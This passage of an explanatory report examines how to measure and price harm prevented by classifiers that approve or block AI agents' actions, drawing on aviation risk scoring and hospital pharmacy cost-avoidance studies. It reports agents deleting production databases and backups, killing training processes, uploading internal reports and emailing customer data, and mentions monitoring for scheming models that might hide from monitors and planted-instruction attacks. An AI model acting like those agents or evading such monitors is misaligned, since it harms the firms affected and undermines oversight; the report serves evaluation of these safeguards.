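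A fairer comparison would use a change that users did not choose. Anthropic was due to make auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. A researcher with access to the data could compare the change in harm on those three plans with the change on Enterprise over the same weeks. The comparison should include all sessions on each plan, whichever mode the user used, because otherwise users' choices would distort it again. It would still be distorted if something else, such as the model, changed for only one group.

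The example firm could get stronger evidence by randomly assigning new sessions to the classifier or to a human approver. It would include only work for which it already considers both acceptable, and count the harm in each group. Serious harm is rare, so the experiment might need to be large. If 0.1% of sessions with a human approver ended in serious harm and the classifier halved that rate, the firm would need roughly 47,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

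## Grading how bad the prevented harm would have been

Some of the example firm's 83 prevented harmful actions would have done far more damage than others. The firm could estimate how much money each would have cost, but many organisations only assign a grade, such as "major" or 7 out of 10. Grading an action takes minutes, and a grade can cover harms with no obvious price, such as an injury or a loss of privacy.

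A grade is also enough for many decisions, without a dollar estimate of the harm. In OpenAI's Codex, a reviewing model can approve or refuse actions in a person's place. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex refuses any action at the critical risk level. A high-risk action can go ahead only if the user has given sufficient authorisation and no rule forbids it. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead where the policy allows.

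Adding or averaging severity grades is misleading. Ten events at grade 1 are not as bad as one event at grade 10, and an average of 4 could describe a month of moderate near misses or a month of trivial ones with one near-catastrophe. Aviation safety specialists addressed this by assigning each grade a number that rises much faster than the grade itself.

### How airlines score an event

The ARMS working group, made up of aviation safety specialists, developed Event Risk Classification (ERC) around 2008. *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), from the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, describes two questions that safety staff answer after reading a report of something that went wrong. The first is what the most credible outcome would have been if the event had escalated into an accident. The second is how effective the remaining barriers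 were between the event and that outcome. Together, the answers determine which cell of a matrix the event falls into.

| Most credible outcome | Barriers effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic accident | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Major accident | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A catastrophic accident means the loss of the aircraft or at least three deaths. Suppose an airliner strays onto a runway where another is about to land, and the landing pilot sees it and climbs away. The most credible accident is a collision, which would be catastrophic. If little besides the pilot's eyesight prevented the collision, the barriers were minimal and the event scores 500.

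Older risk matrices require ratings of severity and likelihood, but likelihood is confusing for an event that has already happened, because it could mean the chance that the event recurs or the chance that it would have ended badly. With ERC, raters judge only how much protection remained between the event and the accident it could have become. ICAO considers this far less subjective, provided that experts judge the barriers. *Event Risk Scoring*, from the risk-management company DNV, describes the same approach as imagining a reasonably foreseeable accident and then judging how close the event came to it.

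An airline can add up the values each month and track the total. One event valued at 2,500 adds more than 600 events valued at 4, so the total mostly reflects the few worst events, as it should.

ICAO also lists weaknesses in ERC. The method treats an accident as a single chain of failures, and nobody has reviewed it since 2010. Its designers did not envisage its use outside aviation, and even an aircraft maintenance company has to write its own list of barriers before using it. A firm that uses ERC for AI agents therefore has to adapt the method itself, and it can't cite the airlines' experience as evidence that its own numbers are right.

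### The European scheme

The European Union wrote a more detailed version into law. *The common European risk classification scheme*, published by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), keeps both questions but replaces much of the grader's judgement with look-up tables.

To find the severity, the grader picks the most likely type of accident from a list of ten, such as an airborne collision, and works out how many people could have died, largely from the size of the aircraft. A table converts the two answers into a letter. X stands for an accident with more than 100 possible deaths, and S, M, I and E stand for progressively smaller ones. (A means that no accident was likely.)

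For the second question, the scheme gives eight barriers fixed weights that add up to 18. For example, the design of aircraft and equipment has a weight of 5, a warning system 3, and a late recovery by the crew 1. The grader adds the weight of the barrier that stopped the event to the weights of the barriers that remained after it. Barriers that failed add nothing. A table converts the sum into a score from 0 to 9, where 0 means the accident happened.

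Each combination also has a number, so analysts can add events up. X0 is worth 1,000,000, and each extra point of barrier score divides the number by ten. For the same barrier score, an S event counts half as much as an X event, and an M event a tenth as much.

Suppose two large airliners are on a collision course and the pilots obey an automatic warning. The warning system contributes 3 points. Late recovery and "protections", a category that includes providence, would still have remained, and they add 1 point each. The sum of 5 gives a barrier score of 3, so the event is an X3, worth 1,000 and coloured yellow. If the warning had failed and the pilots had swerved on seeing each other, the sum would be 2, and the event would be an X1, worth 100,000 and coloured red.

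Small judgements can change the result substantially. If the grader of the first event decides providence would not have helped, the sum drops from 5 to 4, the number rises tenfold and the colour changes to red.

EASA wants to know how close an event came to an accident, so it takes into account the barrier that stopped the event. A firm measuring the harm its classifier prevented has to leave the classifier out of the severity grade, because otherwise a better classifier would make every harm it prevents look less severe.

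### Scales for AI agents

Anthropic compared real sessions on a severity scale from 0 to 10. A 0 is a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Deleting rows from a live database is a 7. The separate grade for how explicitly the user asked for the action is useful because severity is the same whether an agent deletes live data on its own initiative or follows a clear order to do so.

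OpenAI also uses severity levels in an internal monitor that reads its coding agents' work after the fact. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the top level covers rare and serious forms of misalignment, such as coherent scheming. OpenAI's levels grade what an alert suggests about the model, whereas Anthropic's scale grades the damage. METR's tiers for overreach and deception are closer to OpenAI's.

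Firms can't easily compare their severity grades. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard classification for AI incidents, and the AI Incident Database hosts several schemes because reasonable people may classify the same event differently. One of those schemes marks each label as "known" or "potential". A firm could do the same for severity grades, so that readers can tell a grade based on a file's contents from one based on a guess.

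### Two near misses, each graded twice

The table grades two of Anthropic's published cases: the attempt to upload an internal report to a public site, and the mass process kill with queued deletions that threatened running training jobs. These grades are illustrative, since Anthropic's post gives none. The last column uses the airline values, but here "minor" means a limited or recoverable loss, "major" means a serious and lasting loss, and "catastrophic" means lasting damage to the whole company. The classifier does not count as a barrier.

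| Case | Outcome assumed | Anthropic's scale | Adapted ERC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public upload | Most credible: a few outsiders read an ordinary report before staff take it down | 5 | Minor, barriers not effective: 100 |
| Public upload | Worst possible: the report contains the company's most valuable secrets, and a rival copies it | 9 | Catastrophic, barriers not effective: 2,500 |
| Process kill | Most credible: the jobs restart from their last save, and the company loses hours of computing | 5 | Minor, barriers not effective: 100 |
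| Process kill | Worst possible: the saved copies go too, and the company loses weeks of training | 8 | Major, barriers effective: 10 |

On Anthropic's scale, both cases move from below 7 to above it, so a firm that reports how many "serious" harms it prevented could report none or two from the same facts. The scores of 5 are also imprecise, because Anthropic's post describes no anchor between 0 and 7, and another grader might reasonably choose 3. A firm should write its own anchor for each grade, preferably from cases its staff remember.

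The process kill scores lower on ERC under the worse outcome because saved copies protected against losing weeks of training, whereas only the classifier prevented the loss of a few hours. A grader who changes the outcome to "major" without reconsidering the barriers would record 500 instead of 10. If the queued deletions included the saved copies, 500 would be correct, so someone has to check the queue.

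For the upload, the difference between 100 and 2,500 depends on what the report contained, which a reviewer can check by opening it. If it contained the company's most valuable secrets, exposing them was the most credible outcome of the upload.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* makes a similar distinction between kinds of harm. Its reviewer is meant to block sending private data to untrusted destinations, which covers the upload regardless of what the report contained. It also blocks destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage, but killing the process clearly meets that standard only if the saved copies were in danger.

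Always grading by the worst outcome would make grades useless for deciding what to look at first. Stuart Grimsey, a consultant at the aviation safety firm Baines Simmons, points out that under ERC even the worst *credible* outcome would put every event in the top row. Agents would have the same problem, since one with a command line can nearly always destroy something important in principle. As a compromise, the European scheme uses the most likely type of accident but sets the severity by how many people could have died, even though some collisions between full aircraft kill nobody.

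Grading only the most credible outcome can miss a rare disaster, though. If the blocked database deletion had gone ahead, staff would most likely have restored the data, but there was a 3% chance of permanent loss. A sensible precaution is to score both outcomes, each with its own barriers, and keep the higher score. If the firm couldn't survive without the database, permanent loss with limited barriers against it scores 102, while a morning spent restoring the data, with minimal barriers, scores 20.

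### How far reviewers agree

Trained hospital staff showed low agreement in one study when they graded the same events for harm. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020) gave 287 nurses at two hospitals nine written scenarios, such as a mislabelled specimen. Agreement had a kappa of 0.21 for the degree of harm and 0.28 for how long the harm would last, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

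Experience with reporting systems doesn't seem to solve the problem. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) describes two surveys that tested successive versions of a US government harm scale on hospital managers responsible for quality, risk and safety. The first survey went to 921 managers and the second to 13,280. With either version, fewer than 60% of respondents agreed on a single score in three of the nine scenarios. The revision improved agreement on some scenarios and reduced it on others, so better wording has only a limited effect.

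Those scales mainly grade harm that reached a patient. The potential severity of a near miss should be harder to agree on, because each grader first has to imagine the outcome. Disagreement also changes the recorded value more on a scale whose values rise steeply. On ERC, two reviewers who differ by one row record values that differ about fivefold, and if they also differ by one column, the values can differ 25-fold.

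Averaging grades from more people improves reliability, but slowly. If we take 0.21 as the reliability of a single nurse's grade, the standard Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.57 for the average of five nurses' grades. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes numerical scores and independent errors. With only two reviewers, finding out why they differ is usually better than averaging their grades. If one records 100 for the upload and the other records 2,500, they have probably made different assumptions about the report, and the average of 1,300 fits neither set of assumptions.

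Hindsight also distorts grades. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in a set of cases. Everyone read the same account of the care, but some read that the patient's injury was temporary and others that it was permanent. The share who called the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found the opposite distortion with near misses. Their participants judged the manager of a project that had escaped disaster by luck almost as favourably as the manager of one that had succeeded without a near miss.

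A reviewer of a blocked action faces both pressures. The action looks milder because nothing bad happened, but more dangerous because the classifier blocked it. The example firm could reduce the second effect by hiding the verdict from reviewers and mixing some allowed commands in with the blocked ones. The first effect is harder to remove, though asking reviewers to list the barriers before they grade the harm may help.

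### Models as graders

A model can grade thousands of sessions overnight, and Anthropic and METR both use one. It will probably apply a scale more uniformly than 287 nurses would, but it may also make the same mistake in every session. That mistake might largely cancel out in a comparison like Anthropic's, but not if the grader treats a denial in the transcript as a sign of danger, because only the auto mode sessions contain the classifier's denials.

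Severity judgements can also change a control's measured error rate. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's reviewing model on synthetic attacks that use planted instructions to mislead an agent. The model refused 99.3% of the attacks that involved running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When they included other categories, such as destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure dropped to 90.2%. They explain that the model allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to refuse, and that researchers often agreed.

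The researchers may well be right, but they say "often" without giving a rate, and they work for the company that built the reviewer. If a firm accepts the explanation for a miss, it reclassifies the miss as a correct approval, which lowers the miss rate. People should therefore grade the test cases before they see how the control handled them.

The example firm could check a model grader by having two people independently grade 100 past cases and comparing the model's grades with each person's. It should judge the model's agreement with each person against how well the two people agree with each other. If their kappa is 0.21, a model that matches them equally poorly may be no worse than a third human grader, and the firm should probably rewrite its scale before concluding that the model grades badly.

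### Do minor events predict major ones?

Most near misses get low grades. Some people treat them as an early measure of disaster, an idea that goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. The Railway Association of Canada's *Shared Lessons about Near Miss Reporting Across Industries* (2023) still traces the importance of near-miss reporting to this "iceberg model".

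Frank Bird published a different ratio in 1969, after studying about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies. For each serious injury, he found 10 minor injuries and 30 accidents that damaged only property. He added 600 near misses to the ratio based on interviews with workers.

| For each major or serious injury | Minor injuries | Property damage only | No injury or damage |
|---|---|---|---|
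| Heinrich (1931) | 29 | not separated | 300 (no injury) |
| Bird (1969) | 10 | 30 | 600 |

The two ratios differ too much for both to be universal laws, though the two men also defined their categories differently. Nobody can check Heinrich's figures because his original records no longer exist, as Manuele pointed out in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011).

A more serious problem is that the ratio changes as safety improves, so halving minor accidents would not necessarily halve deaths. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that in the Finnish construction industry, years with fewer non-fatal accidents tended to have more fatal ones.

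Severe accidents often have different causes from minor ones. Handrails and safety boots prevent many injuries, for example, but they don't stop workers from overfilling a tower with flammable liquid. That happened at BP's refinery in Texas City in 2005, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. The site's injury rate had been improving. An independent panel led by James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had wrongly taken better injury rates as a sign that its processes were safe.

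SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's internal monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months and none at the highest level. At one severe event for every 29 lesser ones, there would have been about 34 at the highest level. This comparison is rough because many of the moderate alerts came from OpenAI's own deliberate testing. Scheming also differs in kind from carelessness, and a scheming model might hide from the monitor, so the moderate alerts are weak evidence of how often scheming occurs.

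The evidence supports a narrower version of Heinrich's idea, which was about *similar* accidents. Bellamy (2015) analysed some 23,000 workplace accidents in the Netherlands and found that the ratio varied widely between hazards. Within a single hazard, such as falls from a height, the less severe accidents did provide useful information about the causes of the fatal ones. Haas and colleagues also cite statistical research showing that near misses often precede incidents that cause losses. These findings are a good reason to investigate near misses, whether or not the ratio is fixed.

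If an agent is blocked from publishing a report that contains nothing sensitive, that is useful evidence about the risk that it will publish a customer list, because the same failure to check the destination could cause both. Even a hundred blocked deletions of other teams' temporary files would be poor evidence about the risk of publishing either document.

Suppose the example firm grades its 40 episodes on the adapted ERC scale, then fixes a faulty template that had caused most of the minor ones. All figures are invented.

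| Grade | Value each | Episodes before | Episodes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, barriers limited | 4 | 30 | 10 |
| Major, barriers minimal | 100 | 9 | 9 |
| Catastrophic, barriers minimal | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| Total episodes | | 40 | 20 |
| Total value | | 1,520 | 1,440 |

The number of episodes halves, but the total value falls by only 5%. The firm has saved its staff some trouble but barely changed its exposure to a catastrophe. The total value also depends heavily on one judgment. If a second reviewer decides that there was no effective safeguard besides the classifier in the catastrophic episode, that episode's value rises to 2,500 and the total after the correction becomes 3,440.

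A month with no catastrophic episode would be weak evidence that such episodes are rare. If they occur at random, once a month on average, more than a third of months will have none. By the rule of three, even a full year without one would be compatible with a rate of three a year.

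## Putting a money figure on avoided harm

The example firm's 40 episodes scored 1,520 on the adapted airline scale, but nobody can compare 1,520 points with the classifier's monthly bill. To find out whether the control is worth what it costs, the firm has to express both in dollars:

Net value = Σ (*p*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ) − *C* − *F*

The sum runs over the month's episodes of prevented harm. For each episode, *p*ᵢ is the chance that it would have ended in harm under the baseline. The firm can estimate this chance by working through the remaining barriers. *L*ᵢ is the loss the firm should expect from that harm. *C* is the cost of running the control, including computing and the staff who maintain it. *F* is the cost of false blocks, which is mostly lost staff time. The avoided cost is the sum before the firm subtracts *C* and *F*.

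If the baseline is no control at all, the formula leaves out harmful actions the classifier missed, because they would have caused the same loss without it. If the baseline is a human approver who would have caught some of those actions, the firm has to subtract the losses from the ones the approver would have caught from the classifier's total.

The probability and the loss have to describe the same outcome. The blocked database deletion had a 30% chance of running but only a 3% chance of permanently destroying the data. An analyst who multiplies the 30% by the cost of permanent loss gets ten times the right answer. If an episode could have ended in several ways, the analyst should multiply each outcome's cost by its own probability and add the results.

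Suppose the example firm spends $5,000 a month running the classifier. If each of the 400 false blocks takes six minutes of somebody's time at $100 an hour, they cost another $4,000. Both figures are invented, but a real firm could check its own costs against invoices and timesheets, while it would have no such records for the losses it avoided.

### How hospitals price a corrected prescription

Hospital pharmacists have made this kind of estimate for decades, under the name *cost avoidance*. A pharmacist notices a wrong dose or a missing drug and asks the doctor to change the prescription. If the doctor agrees, nobody finds out what the error would have done. A reviewer therefore estimates the probability that it would have led to an *adverse drug event* (harm to a patient from a medicine) and multiplies that by the average cost of treating such an event.

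The best-known version is in Nesbit (2001), *Implementation and pharmacoeconomic analysis of a clinical staff pharmacist practice model*. Pharmacists at an academic medical centre made 4,959 interventions in 12 months, which avoided an estimated $488,436 in costs. They also saved $92,076 directly through differences in drug prices. After expenses, the benefit was $392,660.

Later studies credit Nesbit with a scale of five probabilities: 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. These values appear in *Clinical pharmacists’ interventions for preventing adverse events in critically ill neonates* and in *Cost-outcome description of clinical pharmacist interventions in a university teaching hospital*, by Gallagher, Byrne and colleagues (2014). Gallagher's team applied the scale to a year of work at a hospital site in Cork, Ireland, and put the cost of an adverse drug event at €1,057. The last two columns of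 the table show the results of multiplying out their counts.

| Chance of harm | Example | Interventions | Expected events | Avoided cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (high) | Heart drug amiodarone added without lowering the dose of digoxin | 119 | 71 | €75,000 |
| 0.4 (medium) | Diabetes drug not reduced for a patient with weak kidneys | 1,101 | 440 | €466,000 |
| 0.1 (low) | Antibiotic given twice a day instead of three times | 1,514 | 151 | €160,000 |
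| 0.01 (very low) | Regular bone-strengthening drug left off the hospital chart | 683 | 7 | €7,000 |
| 0 (none) | Switch to a cheaper drug of the same kind | 840 | 0 | €0 |
| Total | | 4,257 | 670 | €708,000 |

About two-thirds of the avoided cost comes from the 1,101 interventions in the medium group. If the true chance of harm there were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the total would fall by a third. Gallagher and colleagues did not test the probabilities against outcomes for patients whose prescriptions go uncorrected. To check the grading, they had two academic pharmacists regrade 100 interventions and found average agreement of 0.74. But reviewers who share a scale can agree closely and still be wrong about how often a medium error hurts someone.

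The hospital reported €8.64 of avoided cost for every euro spent, assuming that doctors followed all of the advice. They are confirmed to have followed it in only 30% of interventions, and in 69% it is unknown whether they did. If only the confirmed 30% counted, the ratio would be 2.59. With the highest published cost of an adverse event instead of €1,057, it would be 47.

The ratio also depends on which staff costs are included. Gallagher and colleagues counted 22.5 minutes of staff time per intervention, or about 1,600 hours in the year. This is roughly one full-time job, at a hospital with 13.8 pharmacist posts available for the work. They acknowledge leaving out the time pharmacists spent finding the errors. The basic salaries for all 13.8 posts would have totalled about €682,000, nearly as much as the avoided cost. Counting all of that would overstate the cost, since pharmacists also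 do other work, but 22.5 minutes per intervention is surely too little.

Borella, Ranft and colleagues (2026) made a more cautious calculation in Leipzig. In *The economic impact of clinical pharmacists in a tertiary care centre*, they counted only the 3,562 interventions in 2021 that doctors had accepted and that led to a concrete change. Four pharmacists and two senior doctors graded a random sample of 221 on a scale with a maximum of 0.5. The researchers multiplied each intervention's median grade by €1,211 and scaled the total up to all 3,562, which gave an avoided cost of €444,386. After subtracting €366,951 in wages for 70% of the pharmacists' time, they calculated a net benefit of €13,467 per full-time post.

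Setting every uncertain input to its most favourable value gave a result of €706,317 per post, and setting every input to its least favourable value gave a loss of €64,190. That loss is about the whole wage cost of a post, so in the worst case the pharmacists' advice avoided almost no cost.

### What critics and defenders make of these figures

Many hospital studies leave out the probability of harm. *Methods used to attribute costs avoided from pharmacist interventions in acute care* (Narayan, Abraham and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies published from 2010 onwards. Researchers reported whether they had assigned a probability of harm in only 18 of them. The reviewers treated the rest as assuming that every uncorrected error would have harmed the patient. Eleven studies named the specific harm, and only one combined a probability with the cost of that harm. The reviewers concluded that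 the published savings are probably inflated.

The same six researchers, Patanwala, Narayan and colleagues, then wrote *Proposed guidance on cost-avoidance studies in pharmacy practice*. They tell investigators to work out what specifically would otherwise have happened to the patient, estimate its probability and cost, and show how the result changes with the assumptions. Even then, they call the result "low-level evidence", suitable as pilot data for planning a clinical trial.

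Rech, Gurnani and colleagues (2021) partly concede the criticism in the largest study in this group, *PHarmacist Avoidance or Reductions in Medical Costs in CRITically Ill Adults*. They collected 55,926 accepted interventions by 215 intensive-care pharmacists at 85 US centres and estimated the avoided cost at $23.4 million. Per pharmacist, that is 9.6 times the average pay and benefits. For categories such as adverse drug events, they assumed a 100% probability of harm. They accept that this may be wrong, since the event might never have happened or a colleague might have caught the error. But they argue that the savings would have to be much smaller before pharmacists cost more than they saved.

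That defence holds up fairly well against the objection about probabilities. If only a tenth of the adverse events in the study's prevention category would have happened, the total would fall to about $18.2 million and the ratio to about 7.5.

A small group of interventions is a bigger problem. Rech and colleagues valued 164 changes to how patients received drugs for dangerously high blood pressure at $3.4 million, or about $21,000 each. These changes are 0.3% of the interventions but 15% of the avoided cost. They also account for 43% of the avoided cost in the researchers' cautious estimate, which uses only the five categories with the best evidence and gives a ratio of 3.3. Without them, that ratio would be about 1.9. The pharmacists might still be a good investment at 1.9, but the 3.3 figure is cautious only if $21,000 is a reasonable value for each change.

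| Study | Avoided cost per intervention | Staff cost included | Benefit for each unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesbit | $98 | Full salaries | 3.1, including direct savings |
| Gallagher and colleagues | €166 | 22.5 minutes per intervention | 8.6 |
| Borella and colleagues | €125 | 70% of wages | 1.2 |
| Rech and colleagues | $418 | Full pay and benefits | 3.3 to 9.6 |

Estimates of what a harm costs vary even more than the ratios do. *Financial impact of medication reviews by clinical pharmacists* values the detection of one drug interaction at €725 and cites other studies that put it anywhere from €285 to €14,943. Some hospitals use a fixed rate to avoid disputes over the value. Relias Media's *Software's financial calculations give power to pharmacy staffing requests* describes a program that assigns every intervention a 2.6% chance of preventing an $8,500 event, which makes each one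 worth about $220. A fixed rate stops staff from inflating the value of their own cases, but it gives preventing a fatal overdose the same value as preventing a trivial mix-up.

Defenders can fairly point out that hospitals must set budgets before perfect data exist, and Gallagher and colleagues make a similar point about the missing Irish figures for the cost of an adverse event. Randomised trials offer better evidence that pharmacists prevent harm at all. Borella and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 15 such trials in which pharmacists' interventions reduced the risk of adverse drug events by about 14%. They present their own figure of 17% as consistent with this, but that figure is the share of recorded pharmacist visits that led to an accepted change. Because it doesn't measure a reduction in harm, its similarity to the 14% isn't evidence that the results agree.

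All four studies in the table count only the costs to a hospital or health service, so they leave out a patient's pain unless treating it costs money. The example firm will leave out similar harm if it counts only its own losses, because a stranger whose personal data leaks may never seek compensation. It should list harm to outsiders separately, even when it can't put a price on that harm.

### Valuing the example firm's 40 episodes

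The firm's analysts sort the 40 episodes into three groups. All the figures are invented.

| Episodes | Chance of harm for each | Loss if harm occurred | Expected loss for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.3 | $2,000 | $21,600 |
| 3 | 0.1 | $50,000 | $15,000 |
| 1 | 0.001 to 0.05 | $20 million | $20,000 to $1,000,000 |
| Total: 40 | | | $56,600 to $1,036,600 |

The groups don't match the severity grades exactly. Of the nine episodes that reviewers had graded as major, six would have caused lasting damage that cost little, such as the loss of an old project archive that staff could rebuild for about $2,000.

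The last episode is the attempt to email the full customer table to an outside accountant. The email would almost certainly have arrived. The accountant would probably have deleted it, though, and a $20 million loss would have required something worse, such as a thief getting into the accountant's mailbox, followed by lawsuits and the departure of the firm's largest customers. The analysts can't agree how likely that was. (A fuller estimate would add the smaller and likelier costs, such as notifying the customers.)

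This one guess produces the entire range. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.003 would add $40,000, more than the $36,600 added by doubling the chance of harm in all 39 other episodes. An analyst's extra time is therefore better spent on the accountant than on the 36 small episodes.

Past cases can narrow the range. Suppose the firm has records of 300 emails that employees sent to the wrong outsider, and none led to a serious loss. By the rule of three, the chance of a serious loss is probably no higher than 1%, which would lower the upper end of the total to $236,600. This estimate holds only if the earlier emails are comparable, and they may not be, because a misdirected invoice is much less attractive to a thief than a table of 38,000 customers.

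The firm can make some decisions without a better guess. The classifier and its false blocks cost $9,000, so the classifier's net value is between $47,600 and $1,027,600, and the firm should keep it either way. But whether to add a further safeguard against leaks for $100,000 a month would depend almost entirely on the guess.

The estimate also depends on what the classifier is compared with. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, people stopped about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. If a human approver would have prevented the same share of the firm's expected loss, the low estimate of avoided cost falls from $56,600 to about $48,000. But at ten seconds for each of 100,000 actions and $100 an hour, an approver would cost the firm about $28,000 a month, which it saves by using the classifier. On the low estimate, the classifier is therefore worth more compared with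 an approver than compared with no check at all, although it prevents less additional harm.

Two shortcuts would inflate the total. Adding up the full losses and ignoring the probabilities gives $20.2 million, which is about 360 times the low estimate and 20 times the high one. The second shortcut is to multiply the *average* probability by the total loss. The study of newborns in intensive care describes its calculation in nearly those words, and the method works there if every adverse event costs the same. At the example firm, the average chance of harm is about 0.28 because most episodes involve likely but inexpensive harm, and applying that average to the $20 million loss gives a total of $5.6 million. The firm has to multiply each episode's probability by its loss before adding up the results.

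### What a killed training job costs

Some uncertain losses can be estimated fairly precisely once somebody looks up a single fact. One example is the mass process kill at Anthropic, which threatened training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Suppose there were 400 GPUs and each costs $3 an hour to rent. The cluster would then cost $1,200 an hour.

If the jobs had died, the bill would have depended on when they last saved their progress.

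| Last usable save | Computing to repeat | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours earlier | 1,200 GPU-hours | $3,600 |
| 120 hours earlier | 48,000 GPU-hours | $144,000 |

The second loss is 40 times the first, although the agent, the command and the number of GPUs are the same. An engineer can tell which figure applies from the time on the newest saved file. If that time isn't available, the engineer can estimate the average loss from the save schedule. A job that saves every six hours loses three hours of work on average if something kills it at a random moment.

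If the queued deletions included the saved files, the company could have lost the entire run, worth $864,000 after 30 days. The analyst still has to multiply any of these figures by the chance that the commands would have worked. If the cluster had an even chance of rejecting them, the $3,600 estimate falls to $1,800.

A company that owns its GPUs would receive no rental bill for the repeated work. If other jobs were waiting for the machines, the rental price is still a reasonable estimate of the company's loss. If the machines would otherwise have sat idle, the loss is closer to the price of the electricity, plus staff time and the cost of the delay.

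### Why a few losses dominate the average

The $20 million episode fits the usual pattern of losses from security failures, in which most are small and a very few are so large that they make up most of the total. Statisticians call such losses *heavy-tailed*. If 99 companies lose $10,000 each and one loses $40 million, the average loss is about $410,000, or 41 times what a typical victim lost. People's heights don't follow this pattern, so adding the tallest person alive to a group of 100 barely changes the average height.

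A common model for heavy tails is the *Pareto distribution*, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α, where *m* is the smallest possible loss and a lower α means a heavier tail. The average loss is α*m*/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. With *m* at $1,000 and α at 1.1, the average loss is $11,000, but half of all losses are below about $1,900, and the largest 1% account for about two-thirds of the total. A firm that averaged 40 such losses from its own records would usually get a figure well under $11,000, because those records would not include any of the rare, enormous losses.

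Surveys can easily go wrong in the other direction. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, by Florêncio and Herley of Microsoft, found that most estimates of the cost of cybercrime got the majority of their total from a handful of unverified answers, sometimes only one or two. Because so few people suffer most of the losses, a survey that represents the population well can still misrepresent the losses.

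SiliconANGLE's *Good News on Security* (2012) quotes two researchers' example of a survey that asks 5,000 people about their losses and scales the result up to a population of 200 million, multiplying every answer by 40,000. One person who falsely claims to have lost $25,000 then adds $1 billion to the national total. Nobody can report a negative loss, so no opposite error cancels this out. The article also quotes the researchers as finding surveys in which one or two people supplied 90% of the estimate. According to Techdirt's *Guess What?* (2012), two respondents to a US Federal Trade Commission survey would together have added $37 billion.

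In the pharmacy literature, too, a single high estimate can raise the average considerably. Schumock, Meek and colleagues (1996) found seven studies that reported a benefit-to-cost ratio. The ratios ranged from 1.08 to 75.84 and averaged 16.7, but the average falls to 6.8 without the highest.

An average cost can therefore mislead a company even when it is applied to the right events. Someone who multiplies the average cost of a data breach by a number of blocked actions is also applying it to the wrong events. Suppose the example firm's manager has read that the average breach costs $4.4 million, a figure assumed for illustration, and makes this calculation. The table starts with the manager's result and corrects one mistake at a time.

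| What the firm multiplies by $4.4 million | Result |
|---|---|
| All 483 denials | $2.1 billion |
| The 83 prevented harmful actions | $365 million |
| The 40 episodes | $176 million |
| The one episode that involved customer data | $4.4 million |
| That episode, with a 0.001 to 0.05 chance of a serious breach | $4,400 to $220,000 |

The last row's use of the average is defensible but crude. An average breach cost is based on breaches that happened and that somebody thought worth reporting, often at companies of a very different size. The firm's own estimate of $20 million is more than four times as high, and it may be a better or worse estimate than the average. But the firm can explain its figure by pointing to the contracts it would lose and the number of customers it would have to notify.

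### What real agent incidents have cost

Records of real losses caused by AI agents would be a better guide than general breach statistics, but few public records state the amount lost. Kumar and colleagues excluded financial loss from their analysis of the Agent Incident Registry because too few sources reported it, so an analyst can't use the registry to work out an average loss. Too few sources also reported whether the damage was reversible.

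In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) looked for damage that involved no attacker. They work for Cyera, a data-security company with an interest in the subject. Starting from 7,246 public reports, they confirmed 344 as relevant to businesses and counted 188 in which an autonomous system did the harm by itself. A language model cleaned and grouped the reports before people reviewed them.

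Halamish and Tokarev's cases show what kinds of loss to expect. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, deleted the production database and then the backups within seconds. An analyst who had assumed the backups were independent of the database would have badly underestimated the loss. At Amazon's cloud business, an internal agent deleted and recreated part of a live environment while troubleshooting, leading to an outage of about 13 hours. They put no dollar figure on either event.

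The only clear loss figure they give is $47,000, for an incident that they say a spending limit would have reduced to $200. They don't identify the incident or explain the sum. In another case, an agent closing a trade moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, without permission. It moved the money between two of the user's own wallets, so the amount transferred was not the amount lost. A firm that puts a value on blocked payments also has to separate the amount transferred from the amount lost, because it can often recover money sent to the wrong account.

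The study's counts are also unreliable, since its text lists 19 cases of financial harm and 65 of deletion while its chart shows 10 and 69. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their sources over-represent dramatic events and probably miss damage that leaves no trace. A typical agent mistake that wastes an hour of someone's time rarely makes the news, so an average from these sources would be too high for everyday mistakes. It could still be too low for silent data corruption, which a company may discover months later or never.

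For now, the example firm will learn more from its own small losses. If it records the staff hours, computing time and refunds for each miss it discovers, it will know within a few months what common kinds of harm actually cost. It could then base its estimate for the 36 episodes, now valued at $2,000 each, on what it spent the last ten times it restored a deleted folder. The $20 million figure will remain a guess because the firm has never had a loss of that size.

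## Why totals of prevented harm come out too high

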